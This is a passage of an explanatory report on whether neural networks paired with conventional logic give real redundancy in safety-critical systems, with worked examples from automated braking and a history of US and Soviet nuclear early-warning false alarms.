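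| Labels generated by the conventional logic | No, because the network learns the logic's mistakes | Labels from people or from a separate sensor, including for objects the logic missed |
| Tuning on the same tests | A little, but both may stay weak on whatever the tests omit | Separate tuning data, and new data for counting coincident failures |
| Computer or power supply | No | Separate hardware, or shared hardware that meets the original level and contains the effects of its faults |
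| Voter | No, because it acts after both channels | Development to the original level, and a safe response to disagreement, late data and the loss of a channel |
| Later retraining | Perhaps, but the earlier evidence no longer applies | A new count of coincident failures after each change |
| Deception in the physical scene | Sometimes, because a pattern that fools a network may not fool written rules | A sensor that measures a different physical property, and tests with staged scenes |

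**Requirements.** SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not people sitting or lying on the road. If engineers gave a conventional channel the same definition of a pedestrian, both channels could work as specified and the car could still drive over someone who had fallen. A requirement for a radar channel to stop the car for any object would include people lying down, but engineers would still have to check that the radar can detect them.

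Labelling images by hand is slow, so engineers may be tempted to use the rule-based tracker from the other channel instead. Suppose that tracker misses people who stand close to parked cars. Those people will be unlabelled in the training images, so the network will learn to treat them as background. If engineers also test the network against the tracker's labels, its failure to detect these people will count as correct. The two channels then share a fault despite their different designs, and comparing their outputs won't reveal it because they agree.

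Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how much training data contributes to shared errors. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple photographs, and calculated the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always fail together. Changing a network's structure made almost no difference. Giving the two networks separate training images reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. In another experiment, each network saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25.

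All of these networks had correct labels. The experiments were small and didn't include written rules, so they don't provide a figure for a network paired with conventional logic. They suggest that engineers should pay more attention to where the data come from than to the type of network.

**Tuning and retraining.** Engineers might adjust the conventional rules until they catch every test pedestrian that the network misses. There would then be no coincident failures on those tests, but that is little evidence about other pedestrians. Borg and colleagues avoided a related problem by training their network on three simulated adults and using different figures for final verification (a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker). All the figures came from the same simulator, though, so a fault in how it draws people could affect every set.

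The two channels can also become less diverse over time. If engineers collect the images on which the channels disagree, label them with the conventional channel's output and retrain the network on them, each update makes the two more alike. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) warns that changing a model can cause drastic changes in other parts of the system. For example, a retrained network might report positions slightly later and disrupt a voter whose timing suited the old version.

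Two good detections are no use if the voter, the software that combines them, discards them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors had detected her, but the software kept reclassifying her and dropped her earlier path each time, so it failed to predict where she was going. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways a monitor can fail, including old information, incorrect thresholds and incomplete coverage. A monitor can also detect a problem correctly but too late to act.

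**Deception.** A life-size photograph of a person on the back of a lorry could fool both a network and hand-written image-processing rules, but a radar would measure the lorry's distance and speed. A metal dummy in the road might fool all three, though stopping would probably still be the right response.

### The sufficiency dilemma

ASIL decomposition requires each element to meet the original safety requirement alone, which leads to a dilemma for a neural network paired with conventional logic:

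- **If the conventional channel meets the requirement alone,** the car is already safe enough without the network. The network may improve performance, but it adds little to the safety argument.
- **If the conventional channel doesn't meet the requirement alone,** the two channels are not redundant. The decomposition is invalid, and the network has to meet the original level in every situation that its partner can't handle.

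Suppose the radar logic is good enough by itself and fails to stop for 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If the network detects half of the pedestrians that the radar logic misses, only 1 in 20,000 gets no response. That could save lives, but the radar logic still needs ASIL D, so the network hasn't made it cheaper to develop.

If the radar logic can't detect pedestrians beside parked cars, the network is the only channel for those pedestrians. Its average performance elsewhere doesn't help them. SMIRK's requirements allow its detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

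Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related problem. Engineers can assure a simple monitor, but it tends to be crude. A monitor that could understand the whole scene would probably need machine learning, and engineers couldn't assure it to the same standard.

### When a simpler condition is enough

The dilemma is less serious if the conventional channel can prevent the hazard without performing the whole function. For example, a car could avoid hitting pedestrians without recognising them if it stopped for every solid object in its path. This rule is stricter than necessary but much simpler. The conventional channel would then meet the safety requirement, and the network could make driving smoother by identifying the objects.

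Such a condition must pass four tests. The condition must prevent the hazard whenever it holds. Engineers must be able to check it with sensors and logic they can assure. The response must be safe and come in time. And the channel must not intervene so often that people switch it off or the system becomes useless. The table applies these tests to several tasks.

| Task | Simpler condition | Is it enough? |
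|---|---|---|
| Keep a drone out of a forbidden area | Turn back before a fixed boundary | Yes, if the position and the map are reliable |
| Keep a slow freight train from hitting obstacles | Stop for anything on the track | Yes, if the sensors can see as far as the train's stopping distance |
| Avoid hitting a vehicle ahead on a highway | Brake when the time to collision is too short | Yes, within set limits on speed and traffic |
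| Avoid hitting a child who may step off the kerb | Pass everyone near the road slowly enough to stop | Yes, but the car may become too slow to be useful |
| Brake hard for pedestrians but never for traffic cones | None that avoids telling them apart | No |
| Decide whether a traffic light allows the car to go | None that avoids reading the light | No |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the drone's boundary, or geofence, as one example. They develop the highway case in another 2024 paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. US rules will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. A basic system uses a simple sensor, such as radar, and control rules based on how vehicles move. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it feasible to assure such a system for a narrow purpose, such as avoiding forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

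They also give objections to the system. It may brake unnecessarily, perhaps because the main driving software was already planning to steer around the object. It brakes harder than an earlier response would have required, and could cause a rear-end collision. It also does nothing about hazards outside its narrow purpose.

A simpler condition can replace only half of SMIRK's requirement. "Brake if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" can be simplified to braking for any object, but "brake only if it is a pedestrian" requires the car to know what the object is. A radar channel can therefore protect against missed pedestrians but not against braking for cones. If braking for a cone is also a serious hazard, the conventional channel meets half of the requirement and makes the other half harder to meet.

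Engineers can sometimes make both halves achievable by changing the response. An unnecessary stop is usually a nuisance at 20 km/h, but it could kill someone at 110 km/h in dense traffic. The same pair of channels might therefore be acceptable for a slow delivery vehicle but not for a car on a motorway.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using a network to reduce how often the emergency system has to act. In their example, the main driving software misclassifies an obstruction as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. A second learned system, which classifies the object only as possibly dangerous, could make the car change lanes earlier.

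This can improve safety considerably. If the emergency system fails 1 time in 1,000 when it is needed, and the network reduces how often it is needed from once every 100 hours to once every 10,000 hours, the accident rate falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. But the calculation assumes that the remaining cases are no harder for the emergency system than the ones the network removed. If the network handles the easy cases and leaves the hard ones, the improvement will be smaller. Either way, the emergency system can't have a lower assurance level, because it is still the last protection.

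The conventional channel must also get its information independently. A monitor may use verified logic to check whether a planned path is clear, but if it gets pedestrian positions from the same neural network as the planner, it will approve a path through anyone the network has missed.

### Three verdicts

| Arrangement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network beside a conventional channel that meets the full requirement at the original level | Acceptable | Safety doesn't depend on the network |
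| Network and conventional channel as equal partners, with different sensors and requirements | Arguable | The lower levels depend on independence that is hard to measure |
| Network and conventional channel with shared inputs, labels or definitions | Unacceptable as grounds for a lower level | One mistake can defeat both |

In the acceptable arrangement, engineers don't need to decompose the requirement, because the conventional channel satisfies all of it. They do have to show that the network can't interfere with that channel and that the network's commands, such as hard braking, can't create another hazard. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) likewise recommends that engineers concentrate on using AI safely within a system instead of trying to show that the AI itself is safe.

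For equal partners, such as B(D) + B(D), the evidence of independence has to be strong. Gottschalk and colleagues give an approximate formula that resembles the beta-factor model, with the correlation ρ between the channels' errors in place of β:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If each channel's failure probability p is 1 in 1,000, the correlation ρ between their failures would have to be well below 0.001 to keep the probability that both fail near the one in a million that independent channels would achieve. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving such a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole pair directly, which here is about three million labelled examples for 95% confidence. Redundancy therefore avoids the testing problem only if engineers have another good reason to believe the channels are independent.

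Engineers often rely on judgement instead. One engineer in the interview study describes using several sensors and algorithms so that it is "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian", which makes the requirements for each component more reasonable. Similarly, a passage of ISO 21448 quoted in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) allows lower validation targets for weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination, "subject to independence considerations". That condition matters because networks using different sensors can share misses, as Cao and colleagues' camera and LiDAR networks did.

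The published analyses are mostly examples and proposals, and they contain no counts of coincident failures for such a pair. The two networks that share a camera and a framework clearly belong in the unacceptable group. The freight-train detector is harder to classify. Its channels use different methods and separate hardware, and a train can usually stop safely when they disagree, but both channels depend on the same kind of sensor viewing the same scene. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar or LiDAR to reduce the risk further, which would also make the design easier to defend as a pair of equal channels.

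Their argument would not currently satisfy European rail standards. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, EN 50129 gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, not against software errors or imperfect machine learning. They propose ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, because it lets engineers include a trained network's remaining errors in the failure model.

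## How do nuclear warning chains use independent sources?

A nuclear warning chain can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. The United States and Russia guard against false reports by comparing data from infrared satellites and ground radars, which are unlikely to make the same mistake. That comparison didn't prevent the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because computers further along the chain displayed attacks that no sensor had reported. Officers recognised those alarms as false largely because some sensor data reached them by a route that bypassed the faulty equipment.

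### The American chain in 1980

The fullest public description is an old one. Two US senators investigated the alarms of June 1980, and Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain how the chain worked at the time:

1. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's exhaust shortly after launch and compared it with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles.
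2. Radars then tracked the missile itself. The Pave Paws radars watched for missiles from submarines. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) detected intercontinental missiles several minutes later.
3. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed the reports and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command center, and the Pentagon's alternate center in Maryland.
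4. Officers at the four posts conferred and judged whether the threat was real.

The satellites and Pave Paws also sent their data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD. An officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's report of submarine missiles against the sensors' own data, but saw the BMEWS data only after NORAD's computers had processed them.

The officers could hold three levels of conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate a detection. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

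False indications were routine, because satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also pick up other sources of heat. In the 18 months to June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, about one every four days. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. Two began with sensors that had detected real objects, and two with NORAD's computers.

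According to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 description in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites immediately after a detection to find out whether the threat was valid, so the officers didn't have to rely on their screens.

### Dual phenomenology and the time it takes

The US military calls the use of two physically different kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". A satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket motor, while a radar detects radio waves reflected from a solid object. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble rocket exhaust in satellite data, but it doesn't produce a radar track. Radar can also produce a false alarm that an infrared satellite would not. In 1960 a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated an attack report, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts.

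The two kinds of sensor can't report at the same time. The Archive gives these approximate figures for the systems of the 1960s and 1970s:

| Source | Warning before impact |
|---|---|
| Infrared satellites, for intercontinental missiles | 25–30 minutes |
| BMEWS radars, for intercontinental missiles | About 15 minutes |
| An early radar system for submarine missiles launched near the coast | 3–7 minutes |

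Satellites are the only source of warning for the first 10 to 15 minutes after they detect an intercontinental missile. An empty radar screen during that time isn't evidence against an attack, because the missiles haven't yet come within the radars' view. Leaders who wait for the radars lose about half of their warning time. If they require both satellite and radar evidence, the failure of either sensor could leave a real attack unconfirmed.

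Submarine-launched missiles leave less time to assess a warning and respond. William Odom, then military assistant to the president's national security adviser, once received a call about a launch off the coast of Oregon. It was a false alarm, but Odom called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*). The call may have concerned the false alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile.

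### November 1979: test data on live displays

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack from a test scenario. Staff had been testing software on the computer system that also handled live warnings. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, states that the test data entered the live computers by accident.

The system automatically sent the false attack warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. These centers all got their information from one source, so their matching displays did not independently confirm the attack.

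*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) reproduces a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter what had contradicted the false warning. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute because they also received sensor data directly. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had found no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false. Meanwhile, fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

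Accounts of the event differ on several points:

- **How the data got in.** In the popular version, which Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, repeats, a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, because the data came from software that was under test and moved to the live display for unknown reasons. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The U.S. Space Force says the plan was to run the simulation on an off-line backup system.
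- **How long it lasted.** Brown told Carter that officers had identified the attack as false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD's assessment.
- **Whether nuclear forces went on alert.** Brown wrote that no nuclear forces increased their alert. Wright says missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes.

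Brown's memo is the account closest to the event, but Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter. The disagreements don't change the location of the fault, which was in the processing stage after the satellites and radars.

NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on an off-site test facility with equivalent computers. Hart and Goldwater describe it as electrically and physically separate from Cheyenne Mountain. This separation removes the shared cause, whereas telling staff to be careful with test data only makes the mistake less likely.

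### June 1980: a faulty chip

The next failure was even further along the chain, in a small computer at NORAD called a multiplexer, which put the results of the analysis into messages for the other command posts. It sent messages continuously, even when nothing was happening, so that the posts could check that the lines worked. These test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

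NORAD's own display received its information by a separate route, so it never showed the false missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. But because of this, officers at NORAD couldn't see what their computer was sending to everyone else.

On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody ordered an alert. The long incident came on 3 June:

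| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles, and a duty officer soon calls a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have all landed already |
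| 32 minutes | A threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. Only the first reason relied on dual phenomenology. The other two depended on the fault being erratic. In 1979, by contrast, the false data came from a realistic scenario and reached every post.

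The officers judged the warning in an orderly way, but their response was less orderly. NORAD had told SAC that it had no sign of a launch, but the crews still started their engines, because the duty officer was under instructions to alert them on any indication of attack. Later, when every post was already convinced that the data were false, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater describe this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also sets off protective measures, and a Pacific Command airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

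On 6 June, NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault when it returned. Engineers had installed a program to stop false messages, but it didn't work, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but the Department of Defense records only a missile display conference, and Hart and Goldwater omit 6 June from their list of threat assessment conferences.

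Some doubt remains about the cause. Contractors who analysed the circuit concluded that the chip was responsible, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD couldn't make it fail again in tests. A fault that writes only 2s also doesn't explain the 9,000 missiles shown on the alternate center's display on 28 May, or the six shown on the Pentagon's on 6 June.

Historians also disagree about when Odom telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, waking him to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive, following the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, dates the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The number of missiles would fit the 1980 fault, but that is weak evidence for the date.

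### Why separate sensors weren't enough

Suppose the satellites and the radars each independently report one false attack a year, lasting ten minutes. The two reports overlap only if they begin within ten minutes of each other, which is a window of 20 minutes out of the 525,600 in a year, so they would coincide about once in 26,000 years. Now suppose that once in ten years, a computer handling both sets of data displays a false attack that seems to come from both sensors. These computer errors would be more than 2,000 times as frequent as coinciding false reports, and better sensors wouldn't reduce their number.

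The figures are invented, but the real equipment was worse. NORAD's computers produced serious false alarms in November 1979 and June 1980, and its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year. The multiplexer could cause a false display at SAC by itself, so it was a failure set with one member.

The direct lines from the satellites and Pave Paws bypassed the processing, so SAC could use them to check it. Without those lines, SAC could only have asked NORAD what the sensors showed. In June 1980 NORAD would have answered correctly, since its own display was correct. In November 1979 its display was wrong too, and its staff had to check the sensor data directly.

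Most of the corrective measures dealt with the processing and the messages:

- **Checks on each message.** A program compared every outgoing message with the data that had gone into it. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short code from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation. The code reveals changes made on the way, but if the sender calculates it from a message that is already wrong, the two results agree. That is why NORAD needed the first check as well.
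- **A display of outgoing messages.** NORAD's staff could now see what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded if the system sent a real attack warning.
- **A new format for line tests.** The test messages no longer had a space for the number of missiles, so a wrong digit couldn't turn one into an attack.
- **A comparison at SAC.** Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the data that came directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.
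- **A permanent voice line.** Brzezinski (1980), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Carter that a secure telephone connection between the centers would let officers override a false computer warning faster.

NORAD also switched temporarily to a backup computer that, according to the Department of Defense, used "completely different hardware and software" from the system that had failed. This was sensible because nobody yet knew whether the fault was in the hardware or the software, and an identical spare would have repeated a software error. The backup couldn't produce some of the displays NORAD used for detailed attack assessment.

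In 1985, after the fixes, GAO told Congress that the system still used incompatible computers and that false events were still occurring (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to starting a nuclear war, and said the people in the system had corrected the machines. In its 1985 testimony, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, since crews can start a bomber's engines without anyone being close to ordering an attack. Hart and Goldwater also questioned whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first, and Brown feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

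### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

In the Soviet case, the error came from the sensor itself. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that Soviet radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders up to 15 minutes of warning. New satellites entered service in 1983 and were meant to extend this to about 30 minutes. For roughly the first 15 of those minutes, the radars could not confirm or contradict a satellite warning.

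Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the center that had to validate such warnings.

Forden and colleagues think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected by high clouds, though they call this a guess based on the geometry. The satellite's designers had chosen an orbit from which it viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, through a lot of air, so that the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight. High clouds are above most of that air, so the atmosphere would absorb less of the light they reflect. That night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line, so clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

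The five reports all came from one satellite, looking from one direction under the same lighting, so they were not independent evidence. Each new patch of bright cloud could add another false report of a launch.

Petrov judged the alarm false, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But the radars could not provide useful evidence until real missiles would have had time to come into view. Until then, Petrov had to rely on what he knew about American strategy and the equipment.

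How close this came to war is uncertain. Forden and colleagues say the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, so Petrov was perhaps not the only person who could have stopped them. Podvig has said that standard Soviet and Russian procedure was to wait for actual nuclear explosions before launching.

The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator, as a backup. It viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so a cloud couldn't reflect sunlight directly at both satellites at once. This simpler kind of diversity addressed one known cause of error and worked during the minutes when radar couldn't, but it wasn't dual phenomenology because both satellites used infrared.

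### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in northwestern Russia detected it, and its altitude and range resembled those of an American submarine-launched Trident missile (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)*, 2022).

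The radar correctly detected a rocket, and the failure was in communication. Norway had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice didn't reach the radar's operators. According to one Russian account, the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather.

A second kind of sensor wouldn't have corrected the 1995 mistake, because an infrared satellite with a view of the launch would have detected real exhaust and confirmed the radar detection. Dual phenomenology can show that something was launched, but not why. The same problem had arisen in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles for training and one of them seemed to be heading towards the United States. The independent source that mattered in 1995 was the missing launch notice, because it didn't come from a sensor.

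Without the notice, officers had to keep tracking the rocket until its path showed that it was moving away from Russia. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would have been less reassuring, because Russian planners had considered an attack that began with a single missile, exploding at high altitude to blind the radars before the others arrived.

Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares accounts that disagree about almost everything that happened after the rocket was detected. President Boris Yeltsin said publicly that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable link to his commanders, for the first time. A former CIA official called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig doubts that the alarm went higher than the early-warning army's command center, and finds it plausible that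 officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. He rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Some Russian accounts suggest that the government had reason to exaggerate because it wanted to look strong during the war in Chechnya, and that the officers in charge of early warning had reason to because they wanted to keep control of it. Yeltsin's statement is therefore poor evidence of how high the alarm went.

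### The sensors up to 2026

Russia's satellites, its second source of warning, were weak for years after the Norwegian launch. In *Discussion on the Current Status of Russian Early Warning System*, a 1999 exchange recorded by an arms control center at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, Podvig said that only three satellites were active and that those in elliptical orbits had two daily gaps in coverage, one of nearly six hours and one of about an hour. Radars would have had to do much of the checking during those gaps. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) concluded that the system could probably detect a massive attack but couldn't be relied on to detect individual missiles.

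Russia has since introduced Tundra satellites and Voronezh radars, including one in Kaliningrad, between Poland and Lithuania (*Russia's modern early warning systems*, 2021). Public information doesn't show how many of the satellites work at a given time, or how Russian computers combine satellite and radar reports.

The United States also still uses both satellites and radars. The Space-Based Infrared System has largely replaced the satellites used in 1980, and its sixth geosynchronous satellite launched in August 2022. The Space Force has ordered a successor to the system. Modernised radars in California, Massachusetts, Alaska, Greenland and England do the work of the original BMEWS and Pave Paws radars.

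In 2023 the US Space Development Agency began launching trial satellites for a low-orbit network meant to keep tracking a missile after its engine stops. The network could confirm or contradict a launch report during the satellite-only interval, before the missile comes into a radar's view. It would be partly independent of the older warning satellites because its satellites are closer to the missile and view it from other angles, but they also rely on infrared. If reports from both sets of satellites pass through the same ground computers, an error there could make both appear to report an attack that neither had detected.

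## What would a neural network paired with conventional logic change in a warning chain?

A neural network could make a warning chain raise fewer false alarms or miss fewer attacks, but a change that reduces one hazard often increases the other. If two channels must agree before officers treat a warning as real, the chain raises fewer false alarms and misses more attacks. If a warning from either channel is enough, the opposite happens. A pair of channels can therefore justify lower assurance levels for one hazard but not for the other.

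ARP4754A and ISO 26262 apply to nuclear warning only by analogy. No aviation or automotive authority approves nuclear warning systems, and both standards address accidents rather than an enemy who might try to deceive both channels at once.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Suppose a satellite channel and a radar channel each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a given day and miss 5% of real attacks. The figures are invented. The table shows the results of different rules for combining the channels. The columns headed "10% shared" assume, as in the beta-factor model, that a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects every channel.

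| Rule | False alarms per day, independent | False alarms per day, 10% shared | Missed attacks, independent | Missed attacks, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 5% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 9.75% | 9.3% |
| Either is enough | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| Two of three must agree | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.7% | 1.1% |

If both channels must agree, independent false alarms coincide with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶ a day, about once in 2,700 years. But the chain then misses an attack if either channel misses it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If either channel is enough to trigger a warning, the chain raises a false alarm on about 0.2% of days, or once every 500 days, and misses 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of attacks.

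Shared causes undo most of the benefit of requiring agreement. A tenth of 10⁻³ is 10⁻⁴, so both channels would report the same false attack about once in 27 years, a hundred times as often as independent channels would. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, an attack reported by both channels is real about 47% of the time when the channels are independent, but less than 1% of the time with the shared causes.

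If both channels must agree to trigger a warning, a false alarm requires errors in both. The failure set is then {satellite, radar}, and their assurance levels might be lower. But an error in either channel alone can cause a missed attack, which makes two failure sets with one member each. Both channels therefore need level A if engineers class a missed attack as catastrophic. If either channel can trigger a warning alone, an error in either can cause a false alarm, so both need level A if a false alarm is catastrophic.

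A third independent channel removes this conflict, because no single channel can cause either hazard if two of the three must agree. ARP4754A would allow all three channels to be at level B, or two at A and one at C. A neural network, which can't exceed level C in aviation, could be the third channel only if the other two were at level A, so it wouldn't make them cheaper to develop. Any software that counted the votes would also need level A.

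Assurance levels don't supply any of the numbers in the table. Developing both channels to level A gives no reason to enter 1% instead of 5% for missed attacks, or to believe that the channels share 1% of their errors instead of 10%. Engineers have to measure those figures, and they have much better evidence about false alarms, which occur in daily operation, than about misses. No country has launched a mass nuclear attack, so engineers have to estimate misses from test launches, space launches and simulations, and a test of one missile may not represent an attack by hundreds. To show with 95% confidence that a channel misses no more than 5% of launches, they would need 59 representative launches in a row without a miss.

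### No output is safe in both cases

If a monitor detects that the obstacle detector on a freight train may be unreliable, it can stop the train. A warning chain has no equivalent safe fallback, because whether silence or an alarm is the right output depends on whether there is an attack.

No simple check is sufficient either, so the sufficiency dilemma returns. A rule that ignored reports of fewer than ten missiles would have rejected the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but it would also ignore a single missile launched to cause the high-altitude explosion that Russian planners feared. If conventional logic could reliably tell an attack from everything else, the network would be unnecessary.

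A safer fallback has to come from what people do after a warning. Officers can call the sensor site, which takes a minute or two. A government can also plan so that it doesn't have to decide on retaliation before missiles land. Podvig describes a Soviet and Russian procedure of this kind, which waits for actual explosions. False alarms would then be less likely to start a war, but if the system missed an attack, people and forces would still lose time to protect themselves.

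### Four places for a network

| Where the network works | Do satellites and radars stay independent? | Hazard it could reduce | Fallback or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the satellite channel, as a filter | Yes, if the radars don't use its output | False alarms | Operators can still examine every track |
| Beside conventional logic on the same satellite | Yes, but the network and the logic count as one channel | False alarms if they must agree, missed attacks if either is enough | The conventional logic, for processing errors only |
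| Combining all the sensors | No, if officers see only the combined result | Either | Direct lines from each sensor |
| Advising officers beside the existing chain | Yes | Either, depending on how officers use the advice | The existing chain |

Northrop Grumman has developed machine-learning software for use within one warning channel, the infrared satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System. C4ISRNET reported that the software is meant to reduce false tracks, which are apparent missile paths with no missile. It compares characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude with those of known missiles and marks tracks that don't look real, but an operator makes the decision. The company planned to deliver the software in early 2025.

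Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. The software would leave about 240 false tracks per launch if it removed 80% of them, or about 360 if it removed 70%, the figure on the developer's own page, Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*. Neither percentage measures how often the software would mark a real missile as false. That risk is probably greatest for new types of missile, because developers have to add each one to the training data. A large attack would give the software many chances to recognise at least one missile, unless they were all of a new type.

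The filter would do little to prevent satellites and radars from raising the same false alarm. If it removed 80% of the satellite channel's separate false alarms in the earlier example, joint false alarms would fall by less than 1%, because nearly all of them come from shared causes. It would mainly save operators' attention. If the filter also raised the satellite channel's miss rate from 5% to 6%, a chain that required both channels to agree would miss 10.7% of attacks instead of 9.75%.

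Leaving the decision to an operator is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Suppose there are 1,200 false tracks for every real launch, and the software marks 960 of the false tracks as false but also wrongly marks one real launch in 100. The operator would then see 96,000 false tracks for each real launch among those marked, and few people would keep checking them carefully.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. American satellites already made such comparisons in 1980. A neural network running beside the conventional logic could make them from the same sensor's data by a different method, so a coding error in the old logic probably wouldn't affect it.

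But the neural network and the conventional logic would both receive the same bright patches if sunlight reflected off a cloud. The network might have learned from past examples to recognise reflections, but the Soviet satellites were new in 1983 and there may have been few examples. Conventional logic could calculate when the sun, a satellite and a missile field were in line and warn officers that reflections were likely, but it couldn't show that nobody had launched a missile at that moment.

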